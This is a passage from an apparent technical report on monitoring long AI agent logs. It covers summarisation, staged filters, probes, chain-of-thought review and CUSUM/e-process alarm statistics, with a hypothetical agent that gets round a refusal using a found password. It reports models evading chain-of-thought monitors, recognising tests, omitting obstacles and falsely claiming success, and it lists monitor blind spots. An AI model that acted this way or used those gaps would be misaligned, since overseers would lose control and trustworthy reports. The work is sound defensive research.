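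Each attack in the study occupied a short stretch of the transcript. The spending agent's refusal, password and login are thousands of events apart. Events spread that far apart may well be harder to catch, but the study didn't test this. Some misses have causes other than length. In one test in *The Oversight Gap*, safe and unsafe cases left the same record, and accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% whether the session had 2 turns or 64.

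### Reading in overlapping pieces

The spending agent's log of six million tokens doesn't fit in any window mentioned so far. A developer could split it into 40 pieces of 200,000 tokens, each sharing 50,000 with the next. The reviewer would then read about eight million tokens, a third more than without overlap, but any stretch of up to 50,000 tokens, or about 167 events, would appear whole in at least one piece.

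The refusal and the login are about 3.4 million tokens apart, so no piece contains both. False alarms also become more likely as the number of pieces grows. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, independently of one another, it will flag at least one piece in 33% of harmless logs of this length.

The reviewer can instead carry notes from one piece to the next, but then mistakes in the notes carry over too. *Gavel* (2026) compared ways of extracting facts from long legal case files. The best piece-by-piece method scored 38.8, and the best method that read the whole file scored 46.9. The piece-by-piece method found many of the facts, but wrong entries persisted from one piece to the next. The two methods used different language models, which may explain some of the difference.

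### Keeping a running summary

A running summary takes this further by updating the notes at every step. *PRInTS* (2025) uses one to score the steps of agents that search for information. In slightly simplified notation, the update is

hₜ = LLM(q, hₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where h is the summary, q is the agent's question, o is the latest tool response and x is the agent's current step. The formula has the same shape as the recurrent network's, but the memory is now text, and a language model decides at each step what is worth keeping. In Guo and Guo's tests, this is how the summaries lost the permissions that the final question was about.

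Summaries can work well for the agent itself. *SUMONE* (2026) describes a small model that compresses an agent's history as it works. On a set of research questions, the model cut the agent's total input by more than 70% while F1 fell by only 0.04, so the summaries kept what the agent needed to answer the questions. A monitor needs other information, such as a record that the agent was denied access to a page and gave up on it.

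There is some evidence that summaries leave out signs of trouble. In *The Complexity Trap* (2025), coding agents that worked from summaries often ran longer than those with their full history, by 15% for Qwen3-Coder 480B. One explanation in the paper is that the summaries hid failures that would otherwise have made the agent stop. In another configuration, though, the simpler method of hiding old tool outputs lengthened the runs instead.

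*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison for safety monitoring, testing a monitor of the same name against an earlier one, MAGE. MAGE updates a fixed-size safety memory after every step. TRACE waits for the whole trajectory, compresses it into 16 vectors, and gives a second model both the vectors and the original text. As the context grew longer, MAGE's score on the LongSafety safety benchmark fell from 78% to 55%, while TRACE's fell only from 79% to 76%. Hong and colleagues suggest that MAGE overwrites weak early clues before later events show their importance.

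TRACE helps a reviewer read a long text, but it keeps the original text, so it still needs a context window large enough to hold it and wouldn't by itself make six million tokens fit. It also can't produce this kind of verdict until the trajectory, or the part under review, is complete.

### Summarising the summaries

In *hierarchical review*, a language model summarises each part of the record separately, and another call to a model reads all the summaries together. An early mistake can't spread from one summary to the next, as it can in a running summary. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this when it first let its Claude models operate computers. The first stage reduced each interaction from as many as hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. The second stage then read hundreds of these summaries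 in one context window, usually all from the same user. It reported on the overall pattern and cited particular interactions so that a person could check them.

Having a model summarize each interaction and then review the summaries together can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. One request to click a button may be a test of a website, but hundreds may come from a click farm defrauding advertisers. Anthropic's system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically mentioned. Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions and judged that 96% of the summaries were accurate enough to assess harm and 98% were complete enough. They had no equally direct measure for the second stage.

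Those percentages apply to one summary at a time, but evidence scattered through the log has to be kept in several. Suppose the research group divides the spending agent's log into 100 parts of 200 events and summarises each in 300 tokens. The second stage then reads only 30,000 tokens. If the refusal, the password and the login each have a 90% chance of being included in a summary, all three are included only 73% of the time. Each part contains two refusals on average, and a summary such as "two refusals, both routine" would omit the name of the payments table. Requiring every summary to list each refused resource by name would prevent that omission.

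*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four language models could detect agents carrying out harmful tasks, such as disabling firewalls and leaking private data. Hierarchical summaries improved the monitors' performance by up to 13%, but the monitors remained unreliable, with an average accuracy of only 77%.

### Collecting evidence before judging

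A reviewer can also search the log for relevant events and judge only those. This keeps the exact wording, which a summary discards. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) found that, in the related problem of remembering long conversations, overlapping 512-character pieces of the original text worked better than a list of decisions, events and other facts that a language model had extracted.

The search misses anything it wasn't set up to find, such as the spending agent's password file if it covered only refusals and logins. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) instructs the reviewer that an empty evidence log "is not proof of safety". It also has the reviewer answer two separate questions, whether the agent stayed within its permission and whether what it did was safe regardless of permission. A serious finding can force a high risk score only if the reviewer has seen the action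 directly and looked for evidence against the finding.

Organising the record before judging it can make the cause of a failure much easier to find. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) compared AgentScope, which builds a structured description of the agent's behaviour, with a language model that read the raw record in one pass. AgentScope found the step responsible for a failure in 28% to 31% of cases, compared with 2% to 4% for the single pass, but it still picked the wrong step more than two-thirds of the time.

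Ordinary code checks some evidence more reliably than a language model does. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a language model read full transcripts along with the code that defined the violations, but missed 12 of 27 safety violations that the code caught and sometimes excused the agent's behaviour. With the servers' audit logs added to its input, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. For the spending agent, code should apply the refusal rule and pass the result to the reviewer, which can then focus on what the requests and replies meant.

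### Cheap filters and expensive readers

Reading every trajectory carefully costs too much for a large deployment, so developers arrange monitors in stages. A filter that needs little compute checks everything, a language model reads what the filter passes on, and an investigating agent examines what the model flags. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an object-recognition system already used this idea in 2001, with a first layer that needed little computation and rejected most of the negative examples.

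Suppose a company has one million trajectories to check. The filter costs $0.001 per trajectory and sends 2% on for a full reading, which costs $0.50 each. The total is $11,000, with $1,000 for the filter and $10,000 for the 20,000 readings. Reading every trajectory in full would cost $500,000.

The price is a lower recall. If the filter passes on 95% of unsafe trajectories and the reader catches 90% of those, the two together catch

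0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

The 90% has to be the reader's recall on the cases that the filter passes on. Its recall on all unsafe trajectories could be quite different, because the filter might pass on mostly the obvious ones. Improving the reader cannot raise the total above 95%.

To find out what the filter misses, the company can send a random 5% of the dismissed trajectories to the reader. These 49,000 readings would cost $24,500, more than twice as much as the two stages themselves. If 1,000 of the million trajectories are unsafe, the filter dismisses 50 of them, and the sample will contain two or three on average, with an 8% chance of containing none. The check therefore hardly raises recall, but it does test whether the filter's recall is really 95%. If the sample contained 20 unsafe trajectories, the filter would have dismissed about 400, and its recall would be closer to 70%.

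In the third stage, unlike the second, an *investigating agent* can use tools to search the log, open the files that the monitored agent changed, and follow leads from one record to another. If the reader catches 855 unsafe trajectories and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones it reads, the investigating agent gets about 1,050 cases. Investigating them at $10 each would nearly double the $11,000 bill.

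Language models that search logs for the cause of a failure tend to stop too early, according to Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*. They collected 50 failed runs, with a median log length of 286,000 tokens, and asked models with search tools to find the cause of each failure. Opus 4.8 had an F1 of 0.471 after its first answer. Telling it three times to reconsider raised this only to 0.479, but telling it to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hadn't examined raised it to 0.608. For GPT-5.5, either instruction raised F1 from 0.356 to 0.569, so the advantage of the second instruction over the first depends on the model.

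On short records, where the first pass had already covered most of the evidence, further prompting often made the models abandon correct answers. Raj and colleagues also knew that every run had failed, so their results don't show how often a model investigating this way would accuse a harmless agent. The results do match the experience of investigators after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files to go through, and each pass turned up evidence that earlier ones had missed.

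### Filters inside the model

The first filter could be a temporal rule or an anomaly detector, but a developer with access to the model's internal calculations has another option. *Activations* are the numbers that a language model calculates inside itself as it processes each token. An *activation probe* is a small classifier trained on them. The simplest kind calculates

p = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the list of activations at a token, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result into a probability. As *GateWatch* (2026) explains, probes are cheap because the model has to calculate the activations anyway. But ordinary logs don't contain activations, so whoever runs the model has to apply the probe during the run and record its score with the event. A company that rents the model over the internet usually can't do this itself.

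Averaging a probe's scores over a long text dilutes the high ones, just as averaging surprise does over a long run, and using short windows helps in both cases. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind found that probes that averaged over the whole text missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. The best design averaged scores over ten-token windows and used the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks, even though its training data contained no long texts. A longer harmless text has more windows that could score high by chance, so the threshold has to suit the text's length.

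There is already evidence that probes can work as the first stage. DeepMind's probes were at least as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of its cost. Using the probes for most cases and sending Flash only the 8% that most needed a second opinion produced fewer errors than using Flash for everything. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) uses a probe to screen all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger second stage. The system uses about a fortieth of the computation of Anthropic's classifier that reads every exchange. It refused 0.05% of real traffic, and more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it produced no universal jailbreak.

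Both companies built these systems to catch people misusing a model, for example to develop weapons or attack computers. A user's dangerous request may leave a clearer trace in the activations than an agent's decision to work around a refusal, and neither result measures how well the systems detect such a decision. The approach in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) might carry over to agents more easily. Its probes flag high-stakes situations, and a language model then judges them more closely. For the spending agent, such a filter might send every use of a credential to the language model, whether or not anything seemed wrong.

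### The agent's written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this *chain of thought* can clarify actions that are ambiguous on their own. If the spending agent resets a password and its reasoning includes "the group asked for this yesterday", the reviewer can check for that request. If the reasoning instead includes "this should get around the refusal", that may be enough to decide the case. The log needs a separate field for reasoning because, as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey, prompts, replies and actions don't count as a record of it.

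Giving monitors the agent's reasoning has so far helped less than one might expect. Tian and colleagues found that it improved their monitors only modestly. In *ScopeJudge*, GLM-5.2's F1 rose from 0.64 to 0.66 when it received the agent's reasoning and the full tool outputs as well as the earlier calls, at nearly twice the cost. Because the reasoning and outputs were added together, the comparison can't separate their effects. Caldwell and colleagues deliberately left the reasoning out of their middle settings because a misaligned agent could use it to persuade the reviewer, just as an outsider could by planting text in a tool's output.

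Models' written reasoning may also be getting less informative. The blog thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, the safety report that accompanies the model, as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The newer model also shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, and is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. thezvi argues that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests, sometimes without any visible sign, and that chain-of-thought monitoring has lost its value where it matters most or soon will. The blog accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they see both the reasoning and the actions.

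If a model can evade monitoring in tests, a reviewer should read less into its innocent-looking reasoning, though the tests don't show how often it evades monitoring in ordinary work. Suppose an agent writes down its plan to get around a refusal in 60% of unsafe runs, and a similar note appears in 0.1% of harmless ones. Finding such a note multiplies the odds that the run is unsafe by 600, and finding none multiplies them by 0.4. If a later model writes the plan down in only 10% of unsafe runs, finding a note still multiplies the odds by 100, but finding none multiplies them by 0.9, which is almost no reassurance. A reviewer can therefore still treat an incriminating note as strong evidence, but harmless-looking reasoning isn't enough to clear a suspicious action.

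## Setting the alarm for a stream that never ends

Evidence that multiplies the odds that a run is unsafe by 600 can still leave the run very probably safe. If one run in a million is unsafe, such evidence raises the odds to only about 1 in 1,700.

Suppose a company checks 10 million trajectories, of which 10 are unsafe. A monitor with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% catches 9 of the 10 and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 1,100 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take about 1,670 hours, most of a working year for one person. Perfect recall would add one true alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

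This calculation assumes one verdict per trajectory. A monitor that follows a running agent produces a verdict after every event, and each verdict is another chance for a false alarm.

### Why a repeated test eventually fires

Suppose the research group tests once an hour whether the spending agent's behaviour has changed, using a standard test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over three days is 1 − 0.95⁷², or 97.5%. A stricter test only delays the false alarms. With a 0.01% chance of an independent error at each event, the chance of at least one false alarm within 20,000 events is 86%.

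Testing all the data so far, instead of each hour separately, doesn't solve this either. The errors accumulate more slowly because the tests overlap, but the test statistic still fluctuates and will eventually cross any fixed limit, even if nothing changes. As *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) explains, a test designed for a fixed sample is no longer valid once someone checks the result early and may act on it.

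In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) monitored a language model that scores another system's answers. A test at the 5% level compared the model's scores with human scores after every new observation, and it raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li proves that an alternative designed for continuous checking keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm within a limit set in advance.

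Almost any useful alarm will eventually fire by chance on an endless stream, so it makes sense to ask how often that happens. The usual measure is the average number of events before a false alarm, which statisticians call the *average run length*.

### A running sum of evidence

The classic method is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed for quality control in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). According to the survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), he wanted a scheme that was easy to use and worked well, and the proofs that it was optimal came later.

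After each event xₜ, the monitor calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ)))

where p₀ is the probability of the event under the baseline and p₁ is its probability after the change. The sum starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold h. Events that are more likely after the change raise the sum, and other events lower it. Because it can't fall below zero, a long harmless period doesn't build up credit that later misconduct would have to use up first.

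Suppose 1% of the spending agent's events are attempts to reach something a website has refused it, mostly harmless retries after rate limits. The group wants to know if this share rises to 3%. Each attempt adds ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.099 to the sum, and each event of any other kind subtracts 0.020, because ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.020. It takes 54 of these other events, or about 12 minutes, to cancel a single attempt. At a 3% share, attempts come every 33 events on average, and the sum gains about 0.44 from one attempt to the next.

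With the threshold at ln(1,000,000) = 13.8, the average time to a false alarm is at least a million events, or 150 days for an agent that never stops. To estimate the delay, divide the threshold by the average evidence per event after the change:

D = 0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132

This gives 13.8/0.0132, or roughly 1,050 events. The alarm therefore comes a little under four hours after the change, when the agent has made about 32 attempts instead of the usual 10 or 11.

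A CUSUM of this kind detects a change in how often something happens. The spending agent's download of the payments table at event 15,700 adds only 1.099 to the sum, the same as any other attempt, so the group still needs the refusal rule to catch it.

### How much delay fewer false alarms cost

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two sets of probabilities. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, used it to set a limit on how fast any detector can be. Let γ be the average number of events before a false alarm. As γ grows, no detector can have an average delay much below

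ln γ / D

This delay assumes the worst case for both the timing of the change and the events that precede it. Lorden also showed that CUSUM reaches the limit as γ grows. In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides (1986) proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal in this sense, even when γ is not large.

False alarms therefore become much rarer in exchange for a modest delay:

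| Events before a false alarm, on average at least | Time for one agent | Threshold | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5 days | 9.2 | 700 events |
| 100,000 | 15 days | 11.5 | 875 events |
| 1,000,000 | 150 days | 13.8 | 1,050 events |
| 10,000,000 | 4 years | 16.1 | 1,225 events |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by 175 events, or 38 minutes. The size of the change affects the delay far more. A CUSUM designed for the right change, with a threshold of 13.8, takes about 96 events to detect a rise from 1% to 10% but about 3,500 to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

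The threshold in this example is also very cautious. If events are independent, the actual average before a false alarm is over 100 million events. A threshold of about 8.8 would reduce that average to around a million and shorten the delay to about 620 events. This delay is less than ln γ/D because Lorden's limit leaves out terms that are still large at this γ. But a developer needs a reliable model of harmless behaviour to calculate such a threshold.

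*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the same theory to the tokens of a language model's answer, where the change is the first hallucinated token. Each hallucinated token carried an estimated 3.5 units of evidence, so with an average of 100 tokens before a false alarm, Lorden's formula gives a shortest delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch them. When the missed hallucinations were included, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

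Most of the gap came from the score given to each token, which captured less than a quarter of the available evidence. A CUSUM with a poor statistical model of the tokens took 41 tokens to raise an alarm, while a better score took 18 without adding up evidence across tokens. Itkin calculates that, with about 120 tokens in a typical answer, flagging only 1% of clean answers requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per token.

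### When the change is smaller than expected

A CUSUM designed for a different change from the one that occurs can be extremely slow to raise an alarm. In the spending agent's case, the sum rises on average only if attempts make up more than 1.82% of events. If their share rises from 1% to 1.5%, the sum still tends to fall, and only a chance cluster of attempts sets off the alarm.

*Many Steps into One* (2026) shows that the delay in such cases is finite, correcting earlier theory that put it at infinity. The delay grows as a power of e^h instead of in proportion to h. For the spending agent, detecting the rise to 1.5% would take around 100,000 events, or about two weeks.

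The group could run several CUSUMs, each designed to detect a different change, and the methods in the next section make it easy to combine them while still controlling false alarms.

### Tests that stay valid whenever one looks

An *e-process* measures evidence as the winnings from a series of bets against the baseline. Suppose a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each event. With x = 1 for an attempt and x = 0 for anything else, the gambler's money is multiplied each time by

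1 + λ(x − 0.01)

where λ is the size of the bet. If the probability of an attempt is at most 1%, this factor is at most 1 on average, so the gambler can't expect to make money. The gambler can change λ at any time, as long as each bet comes before the event. With λ = 2.02, an attempt triples the money and any other event reduces it by 2%, which are the same factors as in the CUSUM.

*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, guarantees that if the baseline holds, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The group could therefore check after every event and raise an alarm at 100 units, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

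The drawback is that the gambler loses money while nothing is wrong. If attempts rise to 3% at the start, the money reaches 100 units after about 350 events. If they rise after 10,000 harmless events, the gambler first has to win back the losses, and the delay grows to about 7,350 events, which is more than a day.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every event. An *e-detector* can add them all up or take the largest. Both versions need only one stored number, M, with a simple update:

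- **Sum (Shiryaev–Roberts):** new M = L × (old M + 1)
- **Largest (CUSUM):** new M = L × max(old M, 1)

Here L is the factor for the latest event. In the worked case, the CUSUM version is the earlier running sum without the logarithm.

If the alarm goes off when M reaches 1/α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α events. To see why, suppose the gambler stakes one new unit before each event. After n harmless events, the gambler has put in n units and on average has a total of at most n. If the gambler stops when the total first reaches 1/α, the average amount put in must be at least 1/α, and so must the average number of events. The guarantee also covers CUSUM, which tracks only the largest bet and so never raises the alarm before the total does at the same threshold.

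An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the group could combine four of them, designed for rises to 1.5%, 2%, 3% and 10%. The average is always at least a quarter of any one of them, so each needs at most four times as much evidence to raise the alarm as it would alone. For the rise to 3%, this adds about 105 events to the delay.

An e-detector controls the average time to a false alarm, which is a weaker guarantee than Ville's limit on the chance of ever having one. Shin and colleagues show how to get the stronger guarantee by giving later e-processes smaller starting stakes, but then the later the change happens, the longer it takes to detect. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) divides the total error budget δ similarly, allowing 6δ/(π²j²) for the jth restart. If δ is 5%, the allowance is 3% for the first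 restart and 0.0003% for the hundredth.

### What the guarantees assume

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, as in the optimality proofs | The shortest worst-case delay for a given average time to a false alarm | Events are independent, and their probabilities before and after the change are known |
| E-process | The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α | The limit on each event's probability holds whatever came before it |
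| E-detector | The average time to the first false alarm is at least 1/α | The same as for an e-process |
| Threshold set on harmless runs | With high confidence, at most a chosen share of harmless runs raise an alarm | Future harmless runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold |

The last three guarantees cover only what happens when nothing has changed, so they don't depend on the size of the change and don't ensure that the monitor will detect it. The size of the change does affect the delay. Shin and colleagues give a limit on the average delay, 1,261 events in the worked case, but it requires the events after the change to be independent.

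E-processes don't need independent events, but the probability of an attempt has to stay within its limit after every possible history. Agents easily break this condition. Suppose the spending agent makes 15 attempts in a row whenever a certain website is overloaded, which happens once every 1,500 events. Attempts still make up exactly 1% of events, but after the first attempt in a burst, the chance of another is over 90%. 13 attempts in a row add 14.3 to the CUSUM, so it raises a false alarm every 1,500 events instead of every million.

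The group could count each burst as one attempt, or use a baseline in which the probability of an attempt depends on the previous event. It could also choose the threshold from complete harmless runs, which include the bursts.

Researchers have met the same difficulty with language models. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) acknowledges that Ville's guarantee doesn't strictly apply to its monitor, because the paper estimated an overall average while the model's outputs depend on what came before. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) tested e-detectors on models that monitor themselves while adapting to their input. A Shiryaev–Roberts detector set to average at least 10,000 steps before a false alarm produced at least 193 alarms in every clean run, with a median of 320. The guarantee also covers only the first false alarm, so it doesn't limit how many follow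 if the detector restarts and its assumptions fail.

A known baseline can be just as hard to get. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the quality of normal dialogues fell from the first turn. As a result, most versions of the detector had no threshold that met a 5% false-alarm target on one of the main measures. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) finds no existing e-detector for a single stream of free text and proposes one that relaxes the usual betting condition.

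When the assumptions do hold, the protection can be worth the slower detection. *What Changed?* (2026) compared detectors on artificial data streams and found that two, DDM and EDDM, raised false alarms on unchanged data at every setting tested. A betting e-process raised none, but its detection delay was about 20% longer. However, *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out that a monitor can be useful without such a guarantee and may miss the errors that matter even with one.

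### Thresholds from harmless runs

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) sets a CUSUM threshold for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success in 64 of those failures. At each step, the monitor combines six signals, including how much the agent writes, how unfamiliar the screen is, and whether its reasoning contains phrases such as "not working". It subtracts 0.5 from the combined score before adding it to a running total, so that the total tends to fall in ordinary runs.

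Kumar and colleagues chose the threshold using only successful runs. They started with a very high one and lowered it in steps, stopping when they could no longer be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was within the allowed limit.

| False-alarm budget | Successful runs that raised an alarm | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 steps |
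| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 steps |

On runs kept out of the calibration, the share of failures the monitor caught was three to five percentage points lower. With a 10% budget it caught 41% of failures, while a CUSUM that used only the number of tokens caught 34%. The monitor did best on long, repetitive failures. It caught none in the media player or the document editor, where the agent typically finished quickly and confidently. These were ordinary failures by an agent with no reason to hide them, so the figures don't show how well the monitor would detect deliberate misconduct.

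Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, applied a CUSUM to the difference between each step and a prediction learned from healthy runs. In Dubey's example traces, the alarm came one step after each planted failure began. On trajectories from another project, the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures with false alarms limited to 5%. Most of those runs ended within three steps of the failure, which left little time for evidence to accumulate. When at least nine steps remained, the monitor caught 51%.

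Neither threshold worked when the agent's model changed. Dubey's monitor, calibrated on a Qwen model, raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs by a Llama model. When Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled. A developer who replaces the model can keep a temporal rule but has to recalibrate a statistical threshold.

### Starting from the number of alarms people can review

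If the company runs 1,000 copies of the spending agent, they produce about 6.7 million events a day. With an average of a million events between false alarms, the company's reviewers get about seven false alarms a day. If they have time for 30 a day, the company could lower the threshold to 12.3, which would reduce the average to 222,000 events, but the delay would fall only from about 1,050 events to 935.

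The extra time would be better spent on more kinds of alarm. Four CUSUMs, each with a threshold of 13.8, would use about 27 of the 30 reviews. Each could count a different kind of event: attempts to access refused resources, uses of new credentials, requests missing from the agent's own log, and changes to security settings.

Repeated alarms use up the same budget. If the CUSUM restarts at zero after each alarm and the agent keeps making attempts at the higher rate, alarms will recur roughly every 1,050 events, or about 19 times in three days. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts these repeats separately from false alarms, because they add work without reporting a new change. The company could attach them to the case already open.

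A company may need to set the acceptable delay before the false alarm rate. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, reverses the usual problem by fixing the delay and then making false alarms as rare as possible. If the company can tolerate a delay of 500 events, the threshold is 500 × 0.0132, or 6.6. This threshold guarantees an average of only about 720 events before a false alarm, which could mean over 9,000 false alarms a day. If events are independent, the real average is nearer 110,000 events, or about 60 false alarms a day. Because the guaranteed and real averages can differ this much, the company should measure the false alarm rate on harmless runs before choosing the threshold. If 60 a day is still too many, it needs a signal that carries more evidence per event.

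For the 10 million trajectories at the start of this section, a limit of 500 false alarms means a false-alarm rate of 0.005%. To be 95% confident of meeting it, the company would need about 60,000 harmless runs with no alarms. Recall would also fall, since the monitor in *CURA* already missed 72% of failures with its false-alarm rate limited to 5%.

A second stage is more practical. A language model could read all 10,009 flagged trajectories for about $5,000, at $0.50 each. If it catches 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, people would review about 108 cases, 8 of them unsafe. At ten minutes per case, this would take 18 hours, compared with 1,670 hours to review every flagged trajectory. The 1% false-positive rate may be optimistic, because harmless runs that the first monitor wrongly flagged are likely to be harder to judge. At 10%, people would need 168 hours to review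 about 1,000 cases.

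## Telling a changed workload from unsafe change

A threshold set on harmless runs works only while future harmless runs resemble them. In a long deployment, harmless runs soon start to look different because people give the agent new tasks and developers update its tools. An alarm after such a change can be statistically correct, since the log data has changed, but still waste a reviewer's time. The monitor therefore also has to help the reviewer find out whether the change is dangerous.

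### What changes during a deployment

Almost anything that changes can do so harmlessly or dangerously:

| What changes | Harmless example | Dangerous example |
|---|---|---|
| Users and tasks | The group asks for school budgets instead of road contracts | Someone asks for officials' home addresses |
| Tool versions | A new downloader splits each file into ten requests | A new browser tool fills in saved passwords |
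| The model | An update makes fewer retries | An update tries other routes after a refusal |
| Stored memories | A note lists the slow websites | A note gives a leaked password as the usual way in |
| Permissions | The group opens one more folder to the agent | Temporary administrator access never expires |
| Goals | The group asks for an extra column | The agent starts to put a complete table ahead of using only public sources |

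New users, tasks and tool versions cause most of the visible change in the logs and are usually harmless. Changes to an agent's memories, permissions or goals may barely alter the hourly totals, but they affect what the agent does in every later task.

*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) distinguishes *data drift*, a change in the inputs an agent receives, P(x), from *concept drift*, a change in how it responds to the same inputs, P(y | x). If the spending agent meets more refusals because it now visits more ministries, that is data drift. If it used to ask a person after 80% of refusals and now asks after 40%, that is concept drift, which is much more worrying.

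A developer may not know that anything has changed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes developers using GPT-4 in March 2023 who reported changes in its coding style and instruction following, although OpenAI had announced no update. The reports appeared on a forum about a week after the change began, and no monitoring alert had gone off. The paper also lists two causes that don't involve the provider: a change in the inputs, and prompts so long that they degrade the model's output.

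### Replaying the same tasks

The most direct way to tell the two kinds of drift apart is to hold the inputs fixed. The research group could keep 200 test tasks with saved copies of the websites, including some tasks that call for a refusal and one that contains a stray password, and run the agent on them every week and after every update. If the agent's live behaviour has changed but its results on the saved tasks haven't, the inputs have probably changed. If its results on the saved tasks have changed too, the agent itself has probably changed.

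*RADE* (2026) measures the difference between versions t and t + 1 as

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

where g(x) is the kind of outcome for request x, such as answering, declining or referring the matter to a person. A high D isn't necessarily bad, because the new version may be better, but it shows which requests to inspect. D misses any change within one kind of outcome, such as a correct answer that becomes a wrong one, so the paper recommends scoring correctness as well. It also recommends a second set of fresh tasks, since the saved ones contain only old situations.

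Even an unchanged model can give different results on the same task. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version of a GPT model gave inconsistent answers 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. If the spending agent's outcomes differ by chance on 5% of tasks, the group should expect about 10 differences among 200, give or take 3. A count of 14 would be weak evidence of a change, and 30 would be strong evidence. Because of this chance variation, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends running each item several times. It also recommends setting separate limits for different categories of risk.

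Weekly replays are worth running even when nobody has announced an update. *A Calibrated Instrument* also reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for ways to detect a replaced model with few queries. Such a check could run more often than a full replay, but it shows only that the model has changed, not whether it has become less safe.

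The group should run the saved tasks twice, once with the agent's current memory and permissions and once with the original ones. If the new behaviour appears only with the current memory and permissions, the model isn't the cause. A replay can still miss changes that appear only in situations the saved tasks don't cover, and it can miss changes if the model recognises the tasks as tests.

### Correcting for a new mix of inputs

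Between replays, a monitor can adjust its baseline to match the agent's current inputs. Suppose that in the reference data, the spending agent sent 80% of its requests to town websites, which refused 0.5% of them, and 20% to ministries, which refused 3%, for an overall refusal rate of 1%. If the agent now sends half its requests to each group, the monitor can weight each old town request by 0.625 and each old ministry request by 2.5, which raises the expected refusal rate to 1.75%. The monitor should then raise an alarm if the actual rate is 3%, but not if it is close to 1.75%.

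*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds a sequential test on such weights. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A shift towards younger patients is harmless if the model has seen many of them and their risk is easy to predict. A shift towards patients much older than those it has seen is harmful, and so is a new microbe that causes especially severe illness in children. A standard test of whether the data have changed can raise an alarm in the harmless case too.

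WATCH runs one detector on the inputs alone and another on how well the outcomes fit the inputs. If the inputs change mildly, it reweights the reference data and continues. If the outcomes stop fitting while the inputs look the same, the way outcomes depend on inputs has probably changed. If the new inputs have no counterpart in the reference data, no weights can correct for them, so WATCH raises an alarm. The false-alarm guarantee requires the weights to be right, which is much harder to ensure for pages of text than for a patient's age.

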